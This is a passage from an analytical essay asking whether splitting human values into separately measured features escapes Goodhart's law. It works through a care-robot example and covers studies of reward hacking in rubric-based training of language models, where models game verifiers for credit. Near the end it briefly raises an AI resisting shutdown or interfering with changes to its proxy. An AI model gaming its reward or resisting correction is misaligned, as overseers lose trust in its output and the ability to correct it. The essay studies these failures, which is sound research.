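# Whether breaking values into features escapes Goodhart's law or only moves it to each feature

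## Proxies, Goodhart's law and values written as features

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known version is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) credits this version to Marilyn Strathern and gives the example of a classroom. Students who sit at the front tend to get better grades, but if a teacher moves the weakest students there, the link between seat and grade will probably disappear.

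Goodhart's law matters for artificial intelligence because designers can rarely write down what people want. They write a score instead, or train one from examples, and the system searches for whatever raises the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the effect matters more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, which makes AI an especially critical case. Some proposals for aligning AI therefore replace the single score with separate scores for many features of a good outcome, such as comfort, company and independence, and a rule for combining them. Critics doubt that this helps, because each feature also needs a measure.

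### True value and proxy

In this section, V is the true value, meaning what people want, and U is the proxy, a stand-in that agrees with V in familiar situations. For example, gross domestic product (GDP) is a proxy for human flourishing. In the economies observed so far, greater wealth has mostly gone with greater well-being. People don't maximise V directly, because nobody has a usable statement of it.

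Whether one exact V exists is disputed. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, points out that a goal can be unknown or incoherent, as when committee members want incompatible things. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, saying that there is no true essence of human value. In his view, people hold pieces of values and preferences about situations they have met or imagined, and these pieces contradict one another when anyone tries to formalise them. V is therefore best read as a convenience. People can agree that a proxy has led to a bad outcome without agreeing on an exact V.

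### Two senses of Goodhart's law

In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong separates two claims that are often both called Goodhart's law. One is that maximising U produces less V than maximising V would. This is trivially true of practically any pair, because the best way to get V is to maximise V. The loss also need not be alarming. If a country maximised GDP and reached nine-tenths of the flourishing it could have had, that would count as Goodhart's law in this sense, even though the country had done rather well.

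The other claim is that when an optimiser pushes U up strongly, V rises more and more slowly and eventually falls. In the GDP example, the country would get worse at everything its people cared about while GDP kept rising. Armstrong argues that this does not follow from U being a proxy. He constructs pairs of U and V in which V keeps rising, and even rises faster than U, so anyone who expects V to fall must be relying on further knowledge about human values.

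A reply to *The reverse Goodhart problem* argues that, by default, the true value V drifts back towards its average as a powerful optimiser raises the proxy U. The optimiser carries the world far outside the range in which anyone saw U and V move together, and their agreement within that range is not, on its own, a good reason to expect agreement beyond it. GDP and flourishing fit this pattern unless there is a better reason to expect them to stay linked. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons do not, because physics ties the two together over a far wider range of conditions, though the commenter notes that a strong enough optimiser would eventually make a black hole and break even this link. On this account, we should ask why a proxy agrees with V, including when the proxy is a measure of comfort or company.

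### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four mechanisms of Goodhart's law and illustrates each with the link between height and skill at basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant later supplied simple models of these mechanisms.

In regressional Goodhart, the simplest kind, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* defines the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is noise, so a very high U usually comes with both a high V and a high X. If V and X are independent and follow the same bell curve with mean zero, a candidate who scores 10 on U has an expected V of only 5. Garrabrant uses the example of height as a proxy for basketball ability. He notes that the best player is 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play less well. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as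 unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, situations where the proxy U takes an extreme value may differ in kind from the ordinary ones where people observed the correlation. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy U is correlated with the goal V but does not cause it, so changing U does not change V. In Garrabrant's example, which reverses the earlier one, someone who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other agents with their own goals learn which proxy the selector relies on and exploit it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height.

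These mechanisms do not all support both of Armstrong's claims. Under regressional Goodhart alone, a higher U still means a higher V on average, and Garrabrant advises continuing to choose the option with the highest score. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* disputes that this should be called Goodhart's law at all. Another mechanism is needed for V to fall, and a mathematical example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* shows how this can happen without an adversary. Let U and V be positively correlated, each with an average of zero, and suppose that only points with U² + V² below some large number n are possible. If we draw k points at random and keep the one with the highest U, raising k tends to improve both U and V while k is modest, because they are correlated. As k grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the edge of the disc at U = √n, where the bound on U² + V² forces V to zero, no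 better than average.

### Features, feature measures and aggregation rules

Manheim (2018) suggests that basketball scouts judge players by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of basketball skills and experience, rather than by height alone. He expects this to predict ability better, but calls it "only a partial solution" unless someone finds a clear causal model of what makes a good player. Proposals to break human values into features apply the same approach on a larger scale.

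A feature is one respect in which outcomes matter, such as comfort or independence. A feature measure, written m, is the function that scores how far a situation has a feature. An aggregation rule, written F, combines the scores into one ranking. A value decomposed into n features is then

U = F(m₁, ..., mₙ).

The letter on the left is U, because the whole expression is still something that a designer wrote down or a machine learned.

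The choice of F, the rule that combines the feature scores, can reverse the ranking of two plans while every measure stays the same. A system that arranges care for an old man who lives alone might score comfort by room temperature and reported pain, company by the hours somebody is in the house with him, and independence by the share of daily tasks he does himself. Suppose one plan scores 9, 9 and 2 on these features, and another scores 6 on each. If F is the sum, the first plan wins by 20 to 18. If F is the minimum, the second wins by 6 to 2. Other rules lie in between, including the soft minimum, a smooth approximation to the minimum.

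Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose between complicated options, are familiar with the gap between a feature and its measure. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* describes their standard procedure, which starts with what the decision maker cares about and breaks it down until each part has an attribute that someone can quantify. Keeney and Gregory, in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people usually give too little thought to choosing attributes. They want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. They also distinguish natural attributes from constructed and proxy ones. An amount of money is a natural attribute, while hours with somebody in the house is a proxy for company, which has no natural unit.

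Errors can enter a decomposed value at several points. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), summarising earlier work, lists three ways in which a proxy reward can differ from the true one, and they match the formula fairly closely. Misweighting gives the right properties the wrong relative importance, which is a fault in F. Ontological misspecification uses different properties to represent the same concept, such as hours of presence when the aim was conversation, which is a fault in one of the measures. Scope misspecification covers the right property over too narrow a range, as when the system counts visitors at home but misses the friends the old man meets in a café.

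### Why anyone decomposes values

One motive for writing values as features is that an agent's model of the world can change. An agent uses its model to predict and evaluate results, and its designers may have defined its goal in terms of the objects in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes this as an ontological crisis, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly notes that things people value may be absent from better models. A goal stated over features has some chance of surviving, because a designer can look for the counterpart of each feature in the new model. Temperature, for instance, survived the move from simple gas laws to a model of bouncing atoms. But Armstrong noted in his AXRP interview that the old idea of temperature has two successors, the quantity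 in modern physics and the feeling of warmth, and a goal about temperature would have to use one of them or balance the two.

The other main reason to break a reward into parts is to inspect it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement, contrasts a bare reward of 0.42 with an audit which finds that the misses were ungrounded guesses about obscure entities. It recommends logging the reward for every component, since a total that a model has learned to game rises without any sign of trouble. *IR$^3$* (2026) applies the idea to a reward function that it has reconstructed. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a few active components, to break each score into parts that a person can read. The parts add up to the score because the last layer of the reward function is linear. The work rests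 on a conjecture that reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task better, is a failure at the level of features. That is a reason to inspect features, but it is also close to what critics of decomposition argue.

Manheim adds that several metrics together are likely to be harder to game than one, because different metrics usually require different behaviour and conflict to some extent.

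### Concept extrapolation and the relocation claim

Much of the argument about features grew out of a research programme on concept extrapolation, which Armstrong pursued with Rebecca Gorman and others. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal defined in one context and extending it safely to a more general one. Its example is death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, which worked because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it, and an AI policeman using the old definition would arrest them for murder. The programme uses the term "splintering" for cases like this, where properties that used to occur together no longer do. Armstrong places the problem at the very centre of AI alignment, because a system's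 model of the world changes as it becomes more capable, and its goals have to change with the model. He grants that no theory shows whether the task is possible.

The critics' best material comes from the same programme. *Reward splintering for AI design* holds that most descriptive labels, including "happiness" and "human being", stand for collections of correlated features rather than fundamental concepts. If happiness is such a collection, comfort and company may well be too, and a measure of either may agree with the real thing only while its features stay correlated. This is the basis for the relocation claim that decomposing a value into features only moves proxy failure to the features. On this view, the single gap between U and V is replaced by a gap between each feature and its measure, plus another between F and the way people would weigh the features themselves.

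Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the case of several metrics only in a footnote, where they expect it to follow "similar dynamics" to the case of one. Similar dynamics could still cause very different amounts of damage. A designer needs to know whether strongly optimising F(m₁, ..., mₙ) harms V less than strongly optimising a single score, or whether it does the same harm through the features.

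## The argument that each feature is itself a proxy

The relocation claim rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An optimiser acts on a feature measure, not on the feature.
2. The measure matches the feature only in familiar situations.
3. Strong optimisation leaves those situations wherever a score is cheap to raise.
4. So at least one feature fails as the single proxy did.

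The care system, for instance, scores company by the hours somebody spends in the old man's house. Those hours usually track company, because the people who visit him come to talk. But a system under pressure to raise the score could pay a stranger to sit in the next room, which would add hours and leave the man as lonely as before. This is the original Goodhart argument with m in place of U, and anyone who accepted it against a single score has some reason to accept it here. However, the second and third premises need repair before the conclusion follows, and the conclusion is vaguer than it looks.

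### Acting on the measure

Premise 1 comes close to describing how training works. Rubric-based reinforcement learning is a clear current example. Developers train a language model on open-ended questions, each with its own checklist. A second model, the verifier, marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met. A rubric is therefore a decomposed value, in which the criteria are the features, the verifier's verdicts are the feature measures, and the weighted sum is the aggregation rule F. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives", because training pushes the model to pass the rubric as the verifier applies it, regardless of what the rubric was meant to approximate. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an especially plain way of gaming a feature, "Vacuous Credit",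 in which a judge gives a criterion a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice even though the required content is absent.

The premise does not show that the measure is wrong in a way that matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks outcomes exactly as the true reward does, so optimising it does no harm.

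Decomposition makes fewer measurement errors harmless. A single score can stretch the true value and still identify the best outcome, as long as it keeps outcomes in the same order. When feature measures are added together, ordering the levels of each feature correctly is not enough, because stretching one measure changes that feature's weight against the others. Suppose plan A gives the old man 2 units of comfort and 5 of company, while plan B gives him 4 and 2. Plan A is better by 7 to 6. If the comfort measure reads double, plan B scores higher by 10 to 9, even though the measure still puts every level of comfort in the right order.

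### How far a measure stays accurate

The word "only" makes premise 2 too strong. Past agreement between a measure and a feature doesn't guarantee that they will agree in new situations, but it isn't evidence that they won't. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition under which a proxy is correlated with the true reward if the two have a correlation r above zero across the situations that some reference policy, an existing way of behaving, visits. The definition doesn't limit how far the two diverge elsewhere. In the paper, an imagined adversary chooses the worst true reward consistent with the correlation, and can make it arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never visits.

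We have better reason to trust some measures than others. One commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* says that no optimiser, however strong, could make inertial and gravitational mass diverge. The commenter also gives an example closer to human values. If the utility of the worst-off person rises without limit, average utility must too. This holds in any future, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

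These cases refute premise 2 as a universal claim, but they exempt few features from the argument. A good thermometer stays accurate far beyond any temperature a person could survive, but the inference from temperature to comfort fails. The measures that stay accurate over the widest range tend to be of physical quantities, which comfort and company are not. The arithmetic link between the worst-off and the average also helps only someone who can already measure utility.

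Premise 2 is also too generous, because measures make mistakes even in familiar situations. Before starting their main training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several candidate verifiers on answers from the model they were about to train, using the majority vote of three leading models as the standard. The small model GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited about 5% in each. An optimiser can exploit these errors by producing more of the ordinary answers that the verifier already overrates, without finding new kinds of answers.

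### Where strong optimisation leads

Premise 3 treats distance from the familiar as the source of danger, but Wahi gives a small counterexample. Suppose a system has three possible outputs, equally likely at the start and each with a true value of zero, and the proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. One method can change the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, a large move away from the overrated output. Another can change them only to about 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a much smaller move towards it. The proxy can overrate the system by at most a third under the first method but by 0.4 under the second, even though the second stays closer to the starting point.

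A better version of the premise is that strong optimisation exploits the errors in a measure, in familiar situations or new ones, wherever that is easier than improving the feature. This version suggests a remedy. The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, considers trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of trash they bring, and so teach them to tear the trash into smaller pieces. The trainers could inspect the whole pool before rewarding them. Steiner's general advice is to use evaluations that are harder to fake than to satisfy honestly. If designers managed this for every feature, the argument would fail at premise 3. Steiner expects the approach to work while people understand what the AI is doing and to fail dramatically once they don't.

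Experiments suggest that the premise holds often but not always. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and trained agents of varying capability on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once agents passed some level of capability. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge cars onto the highway with little disruption, while larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left passengers stuck on the ramp.

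The Atari game shows the opposite pattern. The proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with more parameters usually flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so optimising the proxy helped. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and scored nothing. A proxy can apparently keep tracking the true reward under much optimisation until an agent finds an easy way to satisfy the proxy alone.

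Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect criterion by criterion. At regular points in training, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the verifier was rejected by all three reference models. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Since the training method and settings were the same, more optimisation made the problem worse only with the weaker verifier, though the stronger one still gave some false credit throughout. The exact figures deserve some caution because the reference models may make some of the same mistakes as the verifiers, and each setup had only one training run.

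### Ten units of effort

A constructed example shows how much damage one bad measure can do. The care system has 10 units of effort to divide among comfort, company and independence. Each unit spent on improving a feature adds 1 to that feature and 1 to its score. The system can also spend units on faking company, each of which adds 3 to the company score and nothing to company itself. The true value V is the sum of the three features, and the proxy U is the sum of the three scores.

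If the system spends f units on faking and the rest honestly, then

U = (10 − f) + 3f = 10 + 2f, and V = 10 − f.

Every unit that the system moves from honest work to faking raises the score by 2 and lowers the true total by 1.

| How the system spends its effort | Score U | True total V |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 10 | 10 |
| Half honest, half faking company | 20 | 5 |
| All faking company | 30 | 0 |

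An optimiser of the plain sum therefore puts all its effort into faking. It scores 30 but achieves a true total of 0, when honest effort would have given a true total of 10. The measures of comfort and independence are perfect in this example, but the old man gets neither. Under a sum, the optimiser works on whichever score is easiest to raise, so a flaw in one measure takes effort away from the features that the designer measured well. Other aggregation rules divide the effort differently.

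The size of the flaw hardly matters either. If faking added only 1.1 to the score for each unit of effort, the system would still fake everything, for a score of 11 and a true total of 0, whereas at 0.9 it would fake nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a similar formal example, in which the proxy gives an agent a small reward for reaching an intermediate state that is useful only as a route to the real goal. The agent stays in that state permanently because the small, steady reward has a higher average than going on to the goal, which would earn a large reward once, followed by a very long time in an ordinary state.

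Rubric designers face a milder version of this problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the choice of criteria from the choice of how to combine them, and points out that under the standard weighted sum, a response can miss a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. The model may satisfy the easier criteria without faking anything and still give a worse answer.

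### Three strengths of the conclusion

The conclusion that a feature "fails as the single proxy did" could mean that some failure remains, that the loss is as large as before, or that decomposition gains nothing. People who make the argument can easily show only the weakest of these and then reason as if they had shown the strongest.

The repaired premises do imply that some failure remains, provided that at least one measure has an error the optimiser can easily exploit. Using more features gives more chances for this. If ten measures each had an independent one-in-ten chance of containing an easy exploit, there would be at least one exploit about 65% of the time. A narrow measure is presumably less likely to contain one than a single broad score, but the argument doesn't establish how much less likely.

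A critic needs further assumptions to show that the loss is as large as before. In the effort example, the claim holds if the single score that the features replaced could be faked on the same terms, since the true total would then be 0 either way. But suppose the supply of strangers to hire is limited, so the system can spend at most 4 units on faking company. It would spend the other 6 honestly and reach a true total of 6, a loss of 4, compared with a loss of 10 under a single score with no such limit. The argument's premises are equally true in both versions. Faking must take as little effort and be as plentiful as before, and the aggregation rule must let one inflated score make up for everything else, for the losses to be equal.

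Under the same premises, breaking a score into features can also make the outcome worse. If faking the old single score had yielded only 0.9 per unit, the system would have done the real work and produced a true total of 10. If a designer then replaced that score with features, and faking one of them yielded 3 per unit, the true total would fall to 0. Critics rarely emphasize this possibility, but it may be more worrying than the claim that decomposition makes no difference.

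Mahmoud and colleagues provide some evidence that the loss depends on how well the features are measured. Judges rated answers from before and after training on a seven-point scale, without a rubric. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak verifier and by 0.31 with the strong one. The strong verifier therefore more than halved the loss in both fields, with the same kind of decomposition. However, all of these runs used rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show whether a single overall score would have done better or worse.

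The claim that nothing is gained is even harder to support. Even where the loss is equal, separate features might make an error easier to find or repair, and none of the premises bears on that. For example, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and a stronger judge rejects. Nobody could calculate this share from a single overall score. In the effort example, someone who compared the company score with the man's actual company would know which measure to fix, and lowering the return on faking below 1 would restore the true total to 10. Whether people would notice the error in time is an empirical question.

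### Omitted features, bad measures and wrong weights

How much decomposition can help depends on what is wrong with the proxy. The designer may have omitted a feature, measured one badly, or combined the scores wrongly. Neth draws nearly the same distinctions in *Against Proxy Optimization*, where a proxy may respond to only some of the features that matter, add up the right features with the wrong weights, or use a different feature that is correlated with the right one.

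Pan and colleagues sort their nine rewards into the misweighting, ontological and scope errors described earlier. These types roughly fit this division. Misweighting is wrong aggregation, ontological errors are mostly bad measures, and scope errors omit part of the domain.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the true reward fell in one of four misweighting cases, three of four ontological cases and the single scope case. Nine cases are too few to conclude that wrong weights are the least of a designer's worries, and in two of the cases classed as ontological, the designer left a feature out. The COVID policy ignores political cost, and the glucose controller ignores the economic cost of treatment. If we count these two with the scope error, all three omissions did harm. Wrong weights also did harm in a separate test on the Atari game, where training on a reward that gave too little weight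 to smooth movement first improved the true reward and then reduced it.

A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem* uses target shooting to explain why omitting a feature might be worse than measuring it slightly wrong. A marksman who is slightly off in each direction still hits close to the centre. Disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, as if nothing determined where the bullet should stop and it flew on past the target. A theorem about omitted features supports part of this, but the comparison understates the harm bad measures can do. Getting closer to a slightly wrong aiming point does limited damage because a target has a centre, which a sum of scores lacks. In the effort example, a small error in one measure was enough to bring the true total to zero.

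Recent work on language models often discusses omission and bad measurement together, as compression. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which holds that what people want depends on many features, and that an evaluator compresses these into a score that cannot distinguish some behaviours. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same reward. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce, and repeated adjustment between model and evaluator can make the evaluator's failure to distinguish them permanent. Wang and colleagues recommend decomposing the objective into explicit facets, which they say provides "a much less exploitable optimization target". But they also list rubric grading among the settings where models learn to game the evaluator, so they can hardly think that decomposition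 eliminates the problem.

Wahi adds that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, since a single number can represent the whole ordering that a task needs. He counts as proxy error both the requirements that the evaluator omits and those it assesses wrongly. A longer list of features directly addresses only the omissions.

The medical results of Mahmoud and colleagues show that answers can do better on a rubric and still be worse overall. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for things it should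 avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between this imbalance and the decline in quality only as a correlation, but it is a plausible explanation. A perfect verifier would not have helped, because the rubric barely covered what went wrong.

Decomposition can reduce omissions, since a designer who lists features is likely to include some that a single score would have missed. It works less well for things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but an answer can be misleading or bloated in far too many ways to list.

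Decomposition can reduce some measurement errors but not others. It helps when a narrow feature is easier to check than a broad one. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 cases in which a verifier wrongly gave credit. About a third involved criteria that required two things, where the verifier accepted an answer with only one of them. Splitting each of these criteria in two would presumably have prevented many of the errors. But another third or so came from verifiers treating absent or unstated content as present, and most of the rest came from verifiers accepting a related idea in place of the right one. Both mistakes can also happen with narrow criteria. For example, a verifier that mistakes a vague remark about doctors for advice to see a doctor within a day will still do so when that advice is the only thing the criterion covers.

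Decomposition by itself does least to reduce wrong aggregation, because splitting a value into features creates the need for an explicit rule F to combine them. A single learned score also makes trade-offs between considerations, but they are hidden, whereas a designer who uses features can see the weights and allow for errors in them. Liu and colleagues do this for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. They train the agent against the worst reward of this form consistent with the observed correlation, and in their five test environments the resulting policies had better worst-case results than those from an earlier method. The protection depends on having the right features. If the company score counts strangers in the next room, preparing for every possible weight on that score doesn't help.

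### If people have no exact values

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about how much company the old man has, which a measure may get wrong. Steiner denies that there are facts of this kind for an AI to find. People are physical systems, and anyone who infers preferences from a physical system must first choose how to model it. Several models may fit everything known about a person but imply different preferences. Steiner calls the usual picture, in which human values are a tiny target that an AI will almost certainly miss, "Absolute Goodhart". He prefers "Relative Goodhart", in which we can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

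This applies to single features as much as to V. Company could reasonably be defined by conversation, by the presence of people who care about the man, or by whether he feels lonely. If none of these definitions is the true one, a measure that fits the first but not the others isn't necessarily wrong. A much wider range of measures would then be acceptable, and some of the gaps that premise 2 relies on would be differences between acceptable definitions.

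But most of the argument still holds. The stranger in the next room is not company on any of the three accounts. Steiner himself says that the usual examples of Goodhart's law are mostly cases where people are simply wrong about what optimising a proxy will produce, and that assuming true values handles these cases well. A critic can therefore do without exact values and say that optimising a feature measure may lead to outcomes that are bad on every acceptable account of the feature. In the effort example, the true total of 0 becomes a total of 0 on each account.

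The claim weakened most is that the loss is as large as before. Comparing two losses requires a common scale, but accounts of company that agree about an ordinary week may disagree about which of two unusual arrangements is worse. The critic can still compare the losses where all the accounts agree, but has no general answer where they disagree.

Steiner also describes a failure that the four-step argument leaves out. He thinks that in sufficiently strange situations the idea of a person having preferences breaks down, and that an AI that pushes the world into such a situation has done something bad even if there was no account of the person's values to violate. He would want a trustworthy AI to recognise and avoid these situations. A commenter replies that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent new technologies.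 If so, a designer cannot protect the feature measures just by keeping the system in situations where they are known to work, and somebody will have to decide what "company" or "comfort" should mean where the existing accounts disagree.

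## What happens when a feature is left out

A designer can measure every feature on a list perfectly and still fail because of one that isn't on it. Suppose the care system scores the old man's comfort and company, but nobody thought to include his independence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of omission mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). Their robot has the correct value of every listed feature, so any harm comes from the omission and not from bad measures.

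### The model and its theorem

A state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, ..., sₙ), one for each feature people care about. The true value V(s) rises whenever any feature rises. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every feature, so more of anything uses up resources. Each feature has a lowest possible value. People give a robot a proxy U that depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. All three functions are continuous. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until U is as high as it can go.

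Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every unlisted feature is at its lowest possible value there. Suppose independence were still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on comfort. The new state would be feasible and have a higher U, because U rises with comfort and does not include independence, so the earlier state could not have been final. The same reasoning applies to every unlisted feature, whatever weights the proxy puts on the listed ones.

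Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose the care system divides 10 units of resources among comfort, company and independence, listed in that order. If V is the sum of the three, then (2, 2, 6) and (5, 5, 0) are both worth 10, and taking away all the man's independence doesn't lower V. This changes if each further unit of a feature adds less to V than the one before. Let V = √s₁ + √s₂ + √s₃, and let the proxy be the same formula without independence, U = √s₁ + √s₂.

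| Comfort, company, independence | Proxy U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6) | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| (3, 3, 4) | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The first move makes the man better off, because he had plenty of independence and little else. V peaks at about 5.48, when each feature gets a third of the resources, and then declines. It stays above its starting level until independence falls to about 1.1 units. Someone who checked on him partway through would probably conclude that the proxy was working.

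### When the true value falls

The theorem alone doesn't establish any harm, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a further condition that does. They require that, for any level of true value, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least that much is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Informally, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy pushes true value down to any given level, provided that an unlisted feature can fall low enough.

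They also describe a common kind of case that meets the condition. The condition holds if V and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, the resources needed to increase a feature never fall close to zero, and each feature's sensitivity (the amount V gains from it per unit of resources) never rises as the feature grows and eventually approaches zero. Diminishing returns in people's real values can therefore make an omission more harmful, as the contrast between the plain sum and the square roots suggests.

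Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They value the sum of the four, but limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the squares at or below 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, and its proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes this proxy, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The two researchers repeated the calculation with every possible pair of features as the proxy, and true value ended below its starting point each time.

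Neth accepts the theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because the result depends on how far an unlisted feature can fall. In his example with two features, a state worth 4 satisfies the condition, but optimising for one feature alone ends at about 4.25 because the other feature reaches its minimum before the trade becomes a bad one. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the square-root example, V can't go below zero, yet leaving out independence still does harm.

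Neth proposes two replacements. The first, Minimal Balance, is that the best feasible states all have at least one unlisted feature above its minimum. If this holds, optimising the proxy can't reach the best outcome. The second, Actual Balance, is that some unlisted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. If this holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

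The care example meets both conditions when it starts from (2, 2, 6). The best state without any independence is (5, 5, 0), worth 4.47, which is less than the 5.28 the man had. But if he started at (0.5, 0.5, 9), worth 4.41, even ending at (5, 5, 0) would be a slight improvement. The harm depends on the starting point as well as on the omission, and a proxy that omits a feature does less harm when the listed features start out neglected.

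Actual Balance has the advantage of requiring people only to rank outcomes, and Neth notes that the ranking can have gaps. Someone who doubts that there is one exact V can still accept that a life with no independence would be worse than the man's present one. However, these results concern only where optimisation ends up. Neth says that working out how fast a system gets there requires further assumptions about its route. A system that stopped at (3, 3, 4) would only have benefited the man.

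### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unlisted feature as it found it. The designers give it the true value function with those features frozen at their starting values, so every gain in U is an equal gain in V. In the care example, independence would stay at 6, and the system could only redistribute the other 4 units. It would move from (1, 3, 6), worth 5.18, to (2, 2, 6), worth 5.28, and then stop, even though giving up some independence would help. This remedy guarantees that the proxy does no harm, but it can rule out most of the available benefit. The robot would also have to avoid affecting features that nobody has told it about, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard.

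The second remedy lets people check the state of the world at regular intervals and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. Regular checks guarantee nothing by themselves, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a great deal of an unlisted feature for a tiny gain in a listed one before anybody intervened. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an "efficient" robot. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), a supplement containing the proofs, explains that such a robot reduces unlisted features only when this raises the listed ones. If people list the features with the highest sensitivity, any rise in U close to the current state also raises V. They can repeat this step by step, provided that the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up and doesn't interfere with their changes to the proxy.

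At (2, 2, 6), a little more comfort or company adds more to V than the same amount of independence, so a list with only comfort and company is the right one. At (4, 4, 2), independence adds more, so the list needs to include it. Leaving a feature out is harmless, or even useful, as long as somebody puts it back in time.

The two remedies together give a much stronger guarantee. At each step people list the most and the least sensitive features, and the robot holds the rest constant. If V is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that further units of a feature don't add more value or use fewer resources than earlier ones, the process converges to the best feasible state. The care system would first trade independence for comfort and reach (4, 2, 4). It would then trade comfort for company to reach (3, 3, 4), and trade independence for comfort again to reach (3.5, 3, 3.5). True value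 would rise from 5.28 to 5.41, then 5.46, then 5.47, close to the maximum of 5.48, even though no proxy listed more than two features.

Neth objects that this procedure assumes away the problem. To know which features are most sensitive, people must be able to measure each one and know how much it currently adds to V. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest strategy of optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things get worse and looking for a better one. This requires people to know only whether V is going up or down. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may be delayed or have some other cause. The strategy also fails if the AI resists being switched off.

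Neth's objection seems right for a feature that nobody has thought of. Updating works best for features that people know about but have chosen to leave out for now. If the man's family has never considered his independence, they may see that he is comfortable and in good company, and have no reason to change the list.

### Actions that move many features together

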